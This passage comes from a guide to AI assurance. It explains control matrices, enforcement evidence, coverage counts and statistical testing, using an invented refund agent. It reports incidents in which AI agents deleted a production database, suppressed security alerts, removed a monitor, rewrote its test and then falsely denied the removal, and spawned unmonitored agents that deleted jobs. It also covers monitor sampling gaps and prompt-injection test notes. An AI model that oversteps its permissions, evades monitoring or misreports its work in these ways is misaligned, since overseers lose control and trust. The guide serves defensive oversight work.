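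Scope covers where the claim applies, such as the channels, payment methods and customers. Configuration is the exact setup behind the evidence. Srivastava's list includes the model, prompts, tools, permissions, retrieval sources, memory and the settings of the control itself. This is too much for a table cell, so most developers will prefer to enter a release number that points to a file with the details. People often merge scope and configuration, but they change for different reasons. Opening a new chat channel changes the scope, while rewriting the prompt changes the configuration.

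The owner of each row is a named role with the power to repair the control, not one that can only ask another team for help.

The evidence field points to a record that someone else can open. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) defines 62 controls for AI projects and names in advance the file or record that an assessor must inspect for each one. The assessor works on a frozen copy of the project and scores each control from 0 to 3 using a written rubric. A general description of the project's security does not count as evidence. Assessors still use judgment when they apply the rubric, but a second assessor can open the same file and challenge the score.

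The date is the day the evidence was produced. Entering the day of the last edit instead is an easy mistake, and it makes an old test look recent whenever someone corrects a spelling error. The expiry date is the last day on which the evidence supports the status. The limitation is a sentence stating what the evidence does not establish, and it belongs in the row so that people who copy the claim see it.

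### Splitting a compound control

"Refunds above the limit are blocked" describes several mechanisms that can fail separately. If one part of a control could work while another does not, the parts need separate rows.

| Row | Claim |
|---|---|
| R1 | The payment server rejects any single refund above $200 that the live agent requests by card or bank transfer, whatever the model writes. |
| R2 | The payment server rejects any single refund above $200 that the live agent requests as store credit, whatever the model writes. |
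| R3 | The payment server rejects any refund that would bring the agent's total for one order above $200. |
| R4 | A member of staff reads every claim over $200 and decides whether to pay it before any money moves. |

Cards and bank transfers share R1 because both go through the same code. If a test later shows that they behave differently, the owner can split the row again. Each extra row adds work, because it needs evidence and an expiry date, and a matrix with a thousand rows will soon be out of date. Visa and Mastercard don't need separate rows if the server doesn't distinguish between them.

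Someone will still want a single answer for the group. Huang and colleagues have a rule for combining scores that suits this purpose. They divide the controls behind a protection into mandatory ones, which all have to work, and alternatives, any of which will do. The strength of the protection is

min(lowest mandatory score, highest alternative score).

If there are no alternatives, only the mandatory controls count. Suppose cards and bank transfers score 3 and store credit scores 0. All three are mandatory because a customer can choose any of them, so the protection as a whole gets the lowest score, 0. An average would give 2 out of 3. On HITRUST's scale, two payment methods at 100% and one at 0% average 67%, which falls in the "mostly compliant" band and earns three quarters of the points. Averages are also doubtful because the scores are only ranks, and the step from 0 to 1 may not be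 the same size as the step from 2 to 3.

Huang and colleagues also showed that averages and totals can hide missing controls. They hypothetically raised a fixed set of controls to the top score in five public AI projects and left the other controls unchanged. The overall risk index fell from 324 to 266 in one project. The rating for the worst attack technique did not improve, because controls outside the chosen set were still missing. A developer who summarizes all four refund rows in one sentence should therefore claim no more than the row with the lowest status supports.

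### The refund agent's first row

At the start, the developer has only a design document, so row R1 begins at "declared".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The payment server rejects any single refund above $200 that the live agent requests by card or bank transfer, whatever the model writes. |
| Scope | Web chat in the live product. Store credit is in R2, and several refunds on one order are in R3. |
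| Configuration | Agent release 1.0, payment server release 3.4 |
| Owner | Head of payments engineering |
| Evidence | None yet. The claim comes from the design document. |
| Enforced | Unknown: nobody has shown that live requests go through the check. |
| Tested | Unknown: no test yet. |
| Independently reviewed | Unknown: no review yet. |
| Status | Declared |
| Date | March 2, 2026 (design document) |
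| Expiry | May 1, 2026 |
| Limitation | The document describes how the check should work. It does not show that the check is on or that it blocks anything. |

Because the row is nearly empty, a release manager can see at a glance that the only recorded evidence for the main protection against oversized refunds is a document. The engineers remember deploying the check, but a "yes" under "enforced" requires proof, which will take them an hour to find if they are right.

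A promise to add a control needs an expiry date as much as a test result does. If the promise expires on May 1, the owner has to produce evidence that day, set a new date and explain the delay, or withdraw the claim. Continuum GRC's *Understanding Implementation Status*, a software vendor's guide to the FedRAMP statuses, defines "Planned" only as a control still in the planning phase. That definition includes no deadline, so a control could stay "Planned" for years.

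### Choosing an expiry date

R-BED gives each piece of evidence a review-by date, when somebody has to look at it again, and optionally a hard expiry, after which it no longer counts. An approval to run the system cannot outlast the hard expiry of any evidence it depends on. If the refund test has a hard expiry of June 30, the approval has to end by then, even if the manager signed it for a year.

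Published intervals for reviews and retests range from a month to three years. Under FedRAMP's template, providers review their access control policy at least every three years and the related procedures at least once a year. The Department of Defense expected to assess most contractors every three years. HITRUST's most demanding certificate lasts two years, with an interim assessment after one, and the Cloud Security Alliance calls for a review of policies at least annually or upon significant changes. Where a failure could do serious harm and the controls or evidence are weak, Srivastava proposes retesting each control monthly and letting approvals last at most 90 days. For the least serious cases, Srivastava proposes a yearly retest. Srivastava calls these intervals illustrative defaults, and they are not based on data.

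Three years may be a reasonable expiry period for a policy that seldom changes. The developer of an AI agent, however, may rewrite its prompt every week and replace its model twice a year. Most evidence about the agent's behavior will go out of date because of changes like these, so a calendar date can only be a backstop.

HITRUST also requires a new or repaired control to run in its current state for 90 consecutive days before an assessor may test it as implemented. A control that has run for 80 days gets no partial credit. The rule keeps a company from passing with a control it switched on just before the audit. If a developer replaced its payment check every two months, the check would never qualify, because no version would have run for 90 days.

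Government security programs already treat assurance as something that has to be maintained. FedRAMP's *CSP Authorization Playbook* lists continuous monitoring as the phase that follows a cloud service's authorization. As HITRUST explains NIST's usage, "continuous" means assessing controls often enough to support decisions about risk, rather than constantly, and for most controls an annual audit test is probably not enough. HITRUST's example is a console that shows, almost in real time, what percentage of a company's computers have current antivirus software.

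The refund agent could have a similar display of the share of refund payments that went through the check in the past hour. If somebody switched the check off during a payment outage, the figure would drop at once, so nobody would have to wait for an expiry date to find out. The display would not show whether the check stops a $500 request, since days may pass without one. Srivastava likewise says that automated monitoring shows whether a signal has crossed a set threshold, not whether the controls work. Monitoring can therefore keep "enforced" up to date, but somebody has to repeat the test to keep "tested" up to date.

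### Lowering a status after a change

Srivastava proposes recording which components each piece of evidence depends on, and how strongly. When a component changes, a default table gives the effect on the evidence. If every change invalidated all the evidence, developers would stop updating either their systems or their matrices, but ignoring changes would leave the matrix describing a product that no longer exists.

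| Dependency on the changed component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

"Review" means a person confirms that the evidence still holds. Evidence marked "retest" can support the existing approval until a stated deadline, but it cannot support new decisions, such as giving the agent a higher limit. Evidence marked "invalid" no longer supports the claim.

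Srivastava applies the table to R-BED's own refund agent, which has four pieces of evidence.

| Evidence | Minor model update | Major model update |
|---|---|---|
| Forced attempts to pay refunds above the limit | Retest | Invalid |
| Monitoring drill | No effect | Review |
| Forced attempts to see another customer's account data | Review | Retest |
| Drill on how quickly staff detect a problem | No effect | No effect |

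After the major update, the claim that the server rejects oversized refunds goes back to "unresolved", and whoever approved the system has to review that approval. The detection-speed drill remains valid because it did not depend on the model.

Suppose row R1 has reached "tested" when its developer installs a new model. The entry under "tested" changes from "yes" to "unknown", and the old result stays on file with its date and release number. The entry under "enforced" can remain "yes" once an engineer confirms that the new model's requests still go through the payment server. The row's status then falls to "enforced". If the developer had replaced the payment server instead, both entries would become "unknown" and the status would return to "declared".

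How much the new model should matter is debatable. The server is supposed to reject a $500 request whatever the model writes, which suggests that the test depends critically on the server and only a little on the model. But a new model may use the tools differently, for instance by sending the amount in another format or choosing a payment route that nobody tested. Srivastava does not settle the matter, and describes the dependencies in the example as illustrative assumptions. The label matters a lot because if the team had called the model "relevant" instead of "critical", the same update would have required only a retest, and the claim would have stood until the deadline. The team benefits from choosing the milder label, so it should record its dependencies when it produces the evidence, before it knows which change is coming, and somebody outside the team should approve them.

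If a record lists no dependencies, Srivastava requires a retest after any change larger than a patch, which is a sensible penalty for leaving them out.

Small changes are a bigger gap in the method. A patch never triggers more than a review, and for most evidence it triggers nothing, so a developer could rewrite the whole prompt in forty patches without a single retest. Srivastava acknowledges that the method does not model this and leaves each organization to set a limit on accumulated changes. Almost any limit is better than none. An organization could, for example, treat every tenth patch to a component as a minor change, though the number ten is arbitrary. It could also compare the current prompt with the tested one every quarter.

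Other schemes, such as the Department of Defense's allowance for temporary deficiencies, are more forgiving. The allowance spares contractors from losing points over a problem that they did not cause and are repairing, but it also leaves the score unchanged on the day the protection becomes doubtful. In R-BED, a patch that voided an encryption module's validation would trigger a review of any evidence that depended critically on that module, and the reviewer would be unable to confirm that evidence. In a control matrix, the row's status can drop at once, with a note that the repair is due in two weeks, which is fair to both the developer and the people relying on the control. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines for AI systems similarly have auditors confirm that developers revalidate their security controls after significant model updates.

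Incidents, like changes, can lower a status. If the live agent gives a customer a $500 refund that the control should have blocked, nobody needs a table of dependencies to see which statuses to update. "Tested" becomes "no", and the incident goes into the evidence field. "Enforced" becomes "unknown" until somebody finds out whether the check was off or ran and let the payment through.

### Who may raise or lower a status

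Raising a status and lowering it should have different rules because they carry different risks. An engineer may lose an afternoon confirming that a control is fine after somebody lowers its status by mistake, but a status raised by mistake can stay in place for a long time, as MORSECORP's score of 104 did.

Anyone with a reason should therefore be able to lower a status immediately and without approval, including a support employee who notices an odd payment and the owner, who is often the first to know about a problem. A fixed rule can also lower the status of every row whose expiry date has passed.

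Raising a status should take two people. CIS's tool does this in a workable way. One user scores a measure and marks it complete, then an administrator validates it, which locks the score and evidence files until someone reverses the validation. The second person should open the evidence, since someone who read only the summary would not check anything beyond it. For "independently reviewed", the entry should quote the reviewer's written conclusion, because a developer's paraphrase may make it more favorable. Restoring a lowered status should take the same two-person approval, even if everyone is sure that the repair worked.

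In R-BED, the register of evidence shows only that a decision is due, and a named authority decides whether the product may run. Where a failure could do serious harm, that authority cannot be the person who evaluated the system or the person responsible for its business results. The authority may, for example, keep the refund agent running for two weeks while engineers repeat the test on the new model. Srivastava allows such exceptions if the record gives a reason, an approver and an end date, but they do not change the status of the evidence. For those two weeks the row still reads "enforced", and a shop that asks whether anyone has tested the check with the new model should be told that nobody has.

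## Showing that a control is enforced

The refund agent's first row stays at "declared" until someone shows that live refunds go through the payment check. A control is enforced only if it would still act if the model ignored its instructions, and also if the people who operate the system forgot the policy.

### Instructions, settings and separate checks

A $200 refund limit can take three forms, which give different answers.

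| Form of the limit | If the model ignores its instructions | If staff forget the policy | Highest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence in the agent's prompt | The agent can pay $500. | Nothing but the model applies the limit. | Declared |
| A maximum in a settings file that the agent can edit | The agent can raise the maximum and then pay $500. | The maximum holds until the agent changes it. | Declared |
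| A check on a payment server that the agent cannot edit | The server rejects the $500 request. | The server still rejects it. | Enforced, once the developer shows that the check is on |

In July 2025, Replit's AI agent, which writes and runs software, deleted a customer's production database during a freeze on changes. The customer, software investor Jason Lemkin, had told the agent to alter nothing without permission. The freeze was only an instruction and did not remove the agent's access to the live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said afterwards that the company had begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan and chat without changing code. Separate databases satisfy the first question if the agent has no access to the live one, because it then cannot delete the live data however it interprets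 its instructions.

The editable settings file is easier to mistake for enforcement because it contains a real mechanism, which stops an agent that requests $500 by accident. But an agent that reaches the limit halfway through a task can edit the file and then finish the task.

On October 20, 2026, OpenAI described two cases of this kind, in which agents doing internal coding work had weakened a system that watches for misbehavior. The company said the agents had read routine instructions as permission to do so, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*. On October 3, an agent told not to send messages in Slack, a workplace chat program, took the instruction to cover automatic security alerts as well and had them suppressed. On October 6, another agent removed a monitor while copying code from a version without one.

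*OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that in the Slack case the monitor went on recording its findings, but no alert reached a person. A matrix therefore needs separate rows for "the monitor records misbehavior" and "the monitor alerts a person". In the other case, the agent also replaced an automated test for the monitor's presence with one that required its absence, so anyone relying on that test would have seen it pass when the monitor was gone. When the user asked the agent whether it had removed the monitor, it wrongly answered no.

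OpenAI's monitoring of Codex, its coding tool, is harder for an agent to switch off. *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring*, an article on the Czech site SMARTmania, reports that the monitor runs in the service that processes requests to the model, which the agent cannot reach. Monitoring is easier to switch off in evaluations because OpenAI does not require it there for its weaker models. This exemption presumably needs a way to run the code without the monitor, and an agent that edits the code may find it.

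After the incidents, OpenAI specifically instructed Auto-Review, a check it already required for all internal Codex use, to block attempts to disable monitoring. Help Net Security quotes the company as saying that Auto-Review was already expected to block attempts to get around security measures. The matrix could list the requirement that every internal Codex session pass through Auto-Review as "enforced" if records show that this happens, but testing is needed to measure how often Auto-Review blocks such attempts. OpenAI also plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of each category of workload and to automatically terminate any workload that doesn't meet the requirement. This control is "declared" until it is running.

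The company does not yet know whether its models fail to understand why monitoring matters or have some tendency to avoid it. The answer is important for training the next model but less important for the payment control, because the server rejects a $500 request whether the agent is confused or devious.

### When human approval counts

An approval step counts as enforced only if software holds the action until a person approves or rejects it. If only a handbook requires the approval, the action can go ahead without it whenever someone forgets the rule.

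A hold for human approval is not enough by itself. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) describe automated systems that include people only to meet a formal requirement and were never designed to act on their judgment. The approval step in such a system gives an automated process a "veneer of human oversight". A developer can collect evidence that its reviewers have the power, information and time to provide real oversight.

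The reviewer's power to stop an action is the easiest to check. Pressing "reject" should cancel the payment, and the payment should stay on hold if nobody presses anything. A system that pays automatically after 24 hours without a decision fails this check, because ignoring a payment has the same effect as approving it. Srivastava's method treats a claim of human oversight as refuted if the reviewer can neither block nor reverse the action.

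The screen the reviewer sees is evidence of whether they have enough information to judge a claim. It should show the order, earlier refunds and the customer's messages. If the agent passes on 240 claims a day and one employee has four hours to review them, the employee has an average of one minute per claim. The approval log will show whether they actually spend closer to five seconds on each.

Row R4 cannot be fully enforced as written. It requires that a member of staff "reads every claim over $200 and decides whether to pay it before any money moves". Software can hold the payment until someone decides, but it cannot make them read the claim. The owner should narrow R4 to "the payment server holds every claim over $200 until a member of staff approves or rejects it", which can reach "enforced". Careful reading should get its own row, which stays at "declared". Srivastava would test separately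 whether staff notice bad claims, by planting errors among the claims at a realistic workload.

### Evidence that a control is on

Exported settings, deployment records, access rights and logs of blocked actions together make a good case that a control is enforced. All four should cover the same release and roughly the same dates, since a settings file from March and a log from June may describe different versions of the system.

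Exported settings have to come from the running system, because a design document or a prompt only describes what somebody believed about that system, and they can be wrong. In security evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, its Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the connection had been left open in an outside company's test environment, and the models got into real computer systems. Exporting the network settings before the first run would have shown that the connection was open. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks its evaluation partners to verify the environment's configuration before every evaluation.

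Deployment records show which release went live, where and when. They reveal when a new check has reached only some servers, such as eight out of ten, which is a common problem.

Because the settings file can be edited, the access rights need to be checked to see who or what can change the control. For the payment check, the list should cover every account that can raise the limit or switch off the check, and any other route to the money. An agent with a key to the payment company's own interface can bypass the server even if the check's settings are correct. Agents that can start other agents need the same scrutiny. Srivastava proposes that a delegate should hold no authority that its delegator lacks, which an engineer can verify by comparing their permissions.

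A log of blocked actions shows the mechanism acting on real requests. An empty log could mean that nobody asked for too much, or that the check or the logging was off. The easiest way to find out is to send a request for $201 through the live system, using a test customer, and look for the rejection. A rejection helps show that the check is on, but it doesn't make the control "tested", because one attempt gives little evidence of how reliably the check works.

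### Counting coverage

A control can be fully enforced in one part of a system and absent from another. Coverage is the share of relevant activity that the control applies to, and the total must come from a source other than the control's own log. The payment check's log contains only refunds that reached the check, so coverage calculated from that log alone would always be 100%. The payment company's statement lists every refund that customers received, including any that bypassed the check.

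Suppose the refund agent also answers email, and the developer's staff use an internal copy to rerun failed refunds. An engineer compares a week of card and bank refunds on the statement with the check's log.

| Where the refund started | Refunds paid | Found in the check's log | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web chat | 4,212 | 4,212 | 100% |
| Email | 318 | 251 | 79% |
| Internal staff tool | 90 | 0 | 0% |
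| Total | 4,620 | 4,463 | 97% |

As with store credit, a high total hides the routes that have no check, so the matrix needs a separate row for each route. Web chat can move to "enforced", while email and the staff tool get a "no" in that column. Someone should also find out what happened to the other 67 email refunds.

Gaps between interfaces also occur at companies with far more staff to look for them. Anthropic uses programs called classifiers to inspect exchanges with its models and block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. About 50,000 people used those platforms, generating around 133 million exchanges. The flag that turned off the classifiers also turned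 off the record of what they would have caught, according to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse. A count by interface would have shown the gap without waiting for misuse, because the contractor platforms would have had millions of exchanges and no classifier runs.

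A monitor's coverage often depends on sampling. ai.rud.is lists the shares of internal traffic that Anthropic's monitors read after the event, using figures from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

| Internal traffic | Share monitored |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent software | All |
| High-impact tool calls by common coding agents | 25% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% |
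| Other programmatic traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

"We monitor internal use" would be true of every line, but at 0.2% a bad transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of being read. If sampling is random, it takes about 350 bad transcripts to give an even chance that the monitor reads at least one. The blogger notes that the cyber incidents behind Anthropic's higher risk rating all fell in the 0.2% category. Anthropic also acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable this monitoring, and it withheld the details from the public version. Even the first line, which has full coverage, would need evidence that an agent can't switch the monitor off before it could count as enforced.

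The count should include anything that agents start on their own. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI has seen several cases in which it was monitoring an agent but not a new deployment the agent had launched. One remedy is to route all traffic through a single point, where it is easy to count. In October 2026, NIST and two US security agencies recommended routing agents' network access through a monitored gateway, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

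### Safeguards missing from internal use

Internal use should have its own entry in the matrix because developers often treat it as safer than it is. They trust their employees, but the models used internally may be newer than any on sale and have access to more valuable systems.

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. The company neither logged nor monitored this employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents that skipped permission checks and were also unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of other jobs, and staff learned of the agents only from the deletion, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs but cannot confirm this because there is no monitoring record.

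The permission checks fail both questions in the enforcement test. They depended on how someone had started the agents, and the people in charge had forgotten the instruction that switched the checks off. Anthropic has since added blocking controls that it thinks would very likely have prevented the bypass. But *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the blog thezvi, quotes the company's admission that monitoring still did not cover all employees or all use on the most sensitive machines. On August 31 Anthropic said that it had extended monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its most advanced models, and that it was building controls to keep employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards.

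Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned that the problem is wider. In *'We can't trust them completely'*, a Fortune article from October, Gioino (2026) writes that Chan told reporters that models inside AI companies have not necessarily gone through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Chan called this a possible factor in recent incidents but did not tie it to a specific one.

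The companies' own accounts support part of the warning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, were running under reduced safeguards in an internal evaluation. In the evaluations that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models ran without the classifiers and monitoring it usually adds before general release. These were security tests, and there is a good reason to remove safeguards in such tests, because a model that a classifier keeps interrupting will look less capable than it is. The unmonitored agents are better evidence for Chan's point about everyday work, though they are one case at one company. Nobody has published figures on how common such gaps are.

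Deliberate exemptions also belong in the matrix. The row for classifiers in security evaluations would read "enforced: no", with the reason. The barriers that replace them, such as a sealed test environment, would need their own rows and evidence. Anthropic found that it had relied largely on one barrier, the configuration of the environment.

Broad statements about internal use are hard to turn into rows in a control matrix. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company now monitors frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools. "Most" could mean 55% or 99%, but an auditor could list and count the internal deployments that use tools.

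### Moving the refund agent's row to "enforced"

On April 13, 2026, the head of payments engineering collects the records for row R1. The settings exported from the live payment server show the check switched on with a limit of $200. The deployment record shows release 3.4 on every payment server since March 30. According to the access list, two payments engineers can change the limit, the agent's account can only submit refund requests, and the agent holds no key to the payment company's interface. The log contains two rejected customer refunds, for $240 and $315, and the engineer's own request for $201.

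The release manager opens each record, compares the log with the payment company's statement and confirms the change. The claim, configuration and owner stay the same.

| Field | March 2, 2026 | April 13, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Web chat in the live product | Web chat in the live product: 4,212 of 4,212 card and bank refunds, April 6 to 12. Email and the staff tool have their own rows. |
| Evidence | None yet | Settings export, deployment record, access list, check log, payment statement |
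| Enforced | Unknown | Yes |
| Tested | Unknown | Unknown: three rejections are not a test. |
| Independently reviewed | Unknown | Unknown: no review yet |
| Status | Declared | Enforced |
| Expiry | May 1, 2026 | July 13, 2026, or the next change to the payment server |
| Limitation | The document does not show that the check is on. | The records show that the check was on for web chat. They do not show how reliably it blocks oversized refunds. |

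Either of the two engineers who can change the limit could still leave the check off. An alert whenever the setting changes would reduce this risk, and it would be a separate control with its own row in the matrix.

### Controls inside the model

Some useful controls cannot pass the enforcement test because they are part of the model and depend on how it behaves. For example, developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. A well-trained model also often avoids promising a customer money the shop doesn't owe, which no payment server can detect in a reply.

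Training can greatly reduce covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information relevant to its task. OpenAI taught versions of its models o3 and o4-mini to reason about rules against deception. In tests with the research group Apollo Research, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, according to OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025). Rare but serious failures remained, and some of the improvement may have come from models recognizing that they were being tested.

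Manheim and Homewood count prompts and trained behavior as controls. They argue that if a user gets around them by rewriting the prompt or retraining the model, a control has failed, which is different from never having had one. Srivastava uses the term only for mechanisms outside the model's judgment. The broader definition is more practical for a matrix, because leaving out trained refusals would hide a protection that developers rely on every day. But trained refusals still should not be called enforced. In Anthropic's July incidents, the models still had their safety training when the outside safeguards were off, but they entered real systems anyway.

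Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from an agent into the likelihood of a failure and the damage a failure could do. Progress on training and safeguards has reduced the likelihood, while limits on access cap the damage. A developer therefore has reason to use both kinds of control and to record them in separate rows of the matrix.

For the refund agent, the control could be listed as "the model declines to promise refunds that the shop's policy rules out". The entry under "enforced" is "no: the model applies this itself". If somebody measures the behavior against a threshold set beforehand, "tested" can become "yes", with the model version and the result beside it. The status remains "declared" under the matrix's fixed rule. This understates the evidence for a well-measured refusal, but it keeps buyers from assuming that something outside the model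 would block such a promise.

Some related claims can be marked "enforced". "The live agent runs only model releases that the release manager has approved" qualifies if the deployment system rejects all other releases. "A separate classifier checks every reply before the customer sees it" also qualifies if the agent has no way to bypass the classifier, even though the classifier may itself be a model that makes mistakes.

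## Testing a control and stating what the result supports

Row R1 of the refund agent's matrix is marked "enforced", and the payment server has logged three rejected requests. Three rejections are too few to show that the check is reliable, because even a check that let half of all oversized refunds through would reject three in a row one time in eight. The developer has to measure how often the check fails before marking the row "tested".

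### The steps of a test

1. Write down the claim and the highest acceptable failure rate.
2. Force the failure that the control is supposed to stop.
3. Do this on the configuration that customers use.
4. Count the attempts that reached the control and those that got past it.
5. Compute the highest failure rate that is still plausible given those counts.
6. Compare that rate with the threshold.

For R1 the developer picks a lenient threshold of 0.10, so the test has to rule out a check that lets through more than one oversized request in ten. Srivastava uses the same figure for R-BED's refund agent, but only for a restricted pilot in which people still approve refunds, and notes that a general release would need a far lower one. A developer can choose the threshold based on the losses it could bear. If the agent makes ten oversized requests a month, a failure rate of 0.10 means about one oversized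 payment a month, which a pilot with a few shops might absorb.

A standard security scan may never trigger the failure a control is meant to prevent. SC World, a cybersecurity trade publication, describes an agent that searches internal documents. The agent passed a scan for malicious prompts but still returned classified files to people without clearance. The scan missed this because nobody had tried queries designed to cross that boundary. SC World recommends designing a test condition for each rule. Testing R1 this way requires requests just above the limit and far above it, by card and by bank transfer.

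Waiting for customers to make such requests would take months, since the log shows only two in two weeks. Tricking the model into making them is also slow. In Srivastava's example, testers plant notes with hidden instructions among the agent's documents, and 3 of 20 notes lead to an oversized request. The other 17 don't test the payment check, because no oversized request reaches it. At that rate, the testers would need about 400 notes to produce 60 requests. They can work faster by inserting the oversized requests where the agent calls the payment tool, using the agent's own account and message format. The planted notes are still worth testing, but they belong in another row of the matrix, on whether outsiders can manipulate the model.

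The engineers run the test on the live agent and payment server, using test customers so that no shop loses money. Srivastava's testers send their requests through a sandbox, an isolated copy of the payment system. A sandbox is safer, but its results apply to the live product only if the sandbox and the live product have the same settings.

A refund can also fail for reasons unrelated to the check, such as when the payment company refuses to return $500 on a $40 order. Each test customer therefore needs an order large enough to cover the requested refund, and the engineers should confirm in the log that the check itself rejected the request. They should also mix in ordinary refunds of $200 or less, because a server that rejects every refund would also stop every oversized one.

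If it is unclear whether the control or something else prevents the failure, testers can run the same attempts with the control off. Suppose 12 of 40 attempts succeed without the control and 1 of 80 succeeds with it. The observed rates, 30% and 1.25%, suggest a 24-fold reduction. Srivastava's more cautious comparison divides the highest plausible rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it, which gives 0.41. By that comparison, the test supports only the claim that the control cuts the rate of successful attempts by at least 59%.

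### What a clean run can rule out

Suppose the check lets through a share p of oversized requests, and each attempt is independent of the others. The check stops one attempt with probability 1 − p, and n attempts in a row with probability

(1 − p)^n.

If the check misses 10% of attempts (p = 0.10), it will stop 25 in a row about 7% of the time and 29 in a row just under 5% of the time. It would be quite surprising for such a check to stop all 29.

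The upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run becomes too surprising to accept. For a confidence level c, such as 0.95, the cutoff is the rate that produces a clean run with probability 1 − c. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − c and solving for p gives

p = 1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

By the same equation, the number of clean trials n must be at least ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p) to meet a threshold. Srivastava gives three examples for 95% confidence.

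| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 |

As a rule of thumb, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of clean trials, so a threshold ten times stricter needs about ten times as many trials.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate is 0.10 or higher, a planned test of 29 attempts will come out clean less than 5% of the time. This limit no longer holds if the team repeats the test until it gets a clean run. At a true rate of 0.10, there is a 38% chance that at least one of ten separate batches of 29 will be clean. The evidence field should therefore point to every run, including the failed ones.

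### Testing the refund agent

The refund agent and these test results are invented, with the counts taken from Srivastava's example. On April 20, 2026, the payments engineers force 25 attempts at oversized card refunds, and the server rejects all of them. The exact 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0 to 0.137. Because 0.137 is above the threshold of 0.10, the "tested" entry stays at "unknown". It doesn't become "no", since no oversized refund got through.

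On April 27 the engineers force 60 new refunds, 30 by card and 30 by bank transfer. The server again rejects all of them. The interval now runs from 0 to 0.060, which meets the threshold.

| | 25 attempts | 60 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Oversized refunds paid | 0 | 0 |
| One-sided 95% upper bound | 0.113 | 0.049 |
| Upper end of the two-sided 95% interval | 0.137 | 0.060 |
| Threshold of 0.10 | Missed | Met |

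The formula above gives one-sided bounds. An ordinary 95% interval is two-sided and splits the 5% chance of error equally between its ends, so its upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), the same as a one-sided 97.5% bound. Both methods give the same verdicts here, but they would disagree for any clean run of 29 to 35 attempts, because the two-sided interval's upper end falls below 0.10 only with 36 or more. The team has to name the method in the test plan in advance, or it can pick whichever one passes.

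In Srivastava's version, the developer adds a new server-side check after the 25 attempts, and an independent team then runs the 60. The two results could not be combined and reported as 0 of 85, because the first 25 attempts ran without the new check. In the version here, the server did not change, so the engineers could have added more attempts to the original 25, but those 25 covered only cards.

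If one of the 60 refunds had been paid, the upper bound would have been 0.089, which is still below the threshold. But the entry would have been "no", because the claim in R1 is that the server rejects any oversized refund, and a single payment disproves that. The threshold applies only to tests with no failures, where it sets how much risk the test has to rule out.

A clean test does not rule out risk. A check that lets through one oversized refund in 100 would still have a 55% chance of passing 60 attempts in a row. Over 100 oversized requests in live use, the same check would have a 63% chance of letting at least one through. The figure of 0.060 is the highest failure rate per oversized request that remains plausible after the test, not an estimate of the actual rate, which may be far lower or zero. It does not measure how often such requests occur.

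The figure also depends on treating card and bank payments as one group. For bank transfers alone, 30 clean attempts give an upper bound of 0.116, which would miss the threshold. Combining them is reasonable because both go through the same code, but a shop that pays every refund by bank transfer should know that the figure includes card payments.

Some controls are meant to catch incidents, so their test results need a lower bound on the success rate. In Srivastava's example, staff respond in time in all 10 drills, and the lower end of the interval for that rate is 0.692. The result is therefore compatible with staff failing to respond in time to three incidents in ten.

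These calculations are reliable only if the sample is sound. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that valid statistical testing requires testers to draw cases at random from the conditions the system will meet, reproduce its real environment and judge each result correctly. The future also has to resemble the past. Sending the same $500 request 2,995 times would satisfy the formula but provide little more evidence than one trial, because ordinary software usually treats identical requests identically. The engineers should vary the amounts, customers and order histories, and record how they chose them.

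Testing alone is also not enough when failures have to be extremely rare. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours, as aviation requires, would take about 115,000 years of testing. Aircraft engineers reach that level of confidence by also examining the design. The same approach works for the payment check because it is conventional software. A programmer can read the lines that compare the amount with the limit and work out what they do for amounts nobody tested. Nobody can yet read a language model that thoroughly, which is why Bloomfield and Rushby recommend surrounding AI components with simpler ones that people understand.

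The release manager opens the records of both tests and confirms the change to R1. The claim, scope, configuration and owner stay the same.

| Field | April 13, 2026 | April 27, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Settings export, deployment record, access list, check log, payment statement | The same records, the test plan of April 17, and the results of both tests |
| Enforced | Yes | Yes |
| Tested | Unknown | Yes: 0 of 60 forced refunds paid, upper bound 0.060, threshold 0.10 |
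| Independently reviewed | Unknown | Unknown: no review yet |
| Status | Enforced | Tested |
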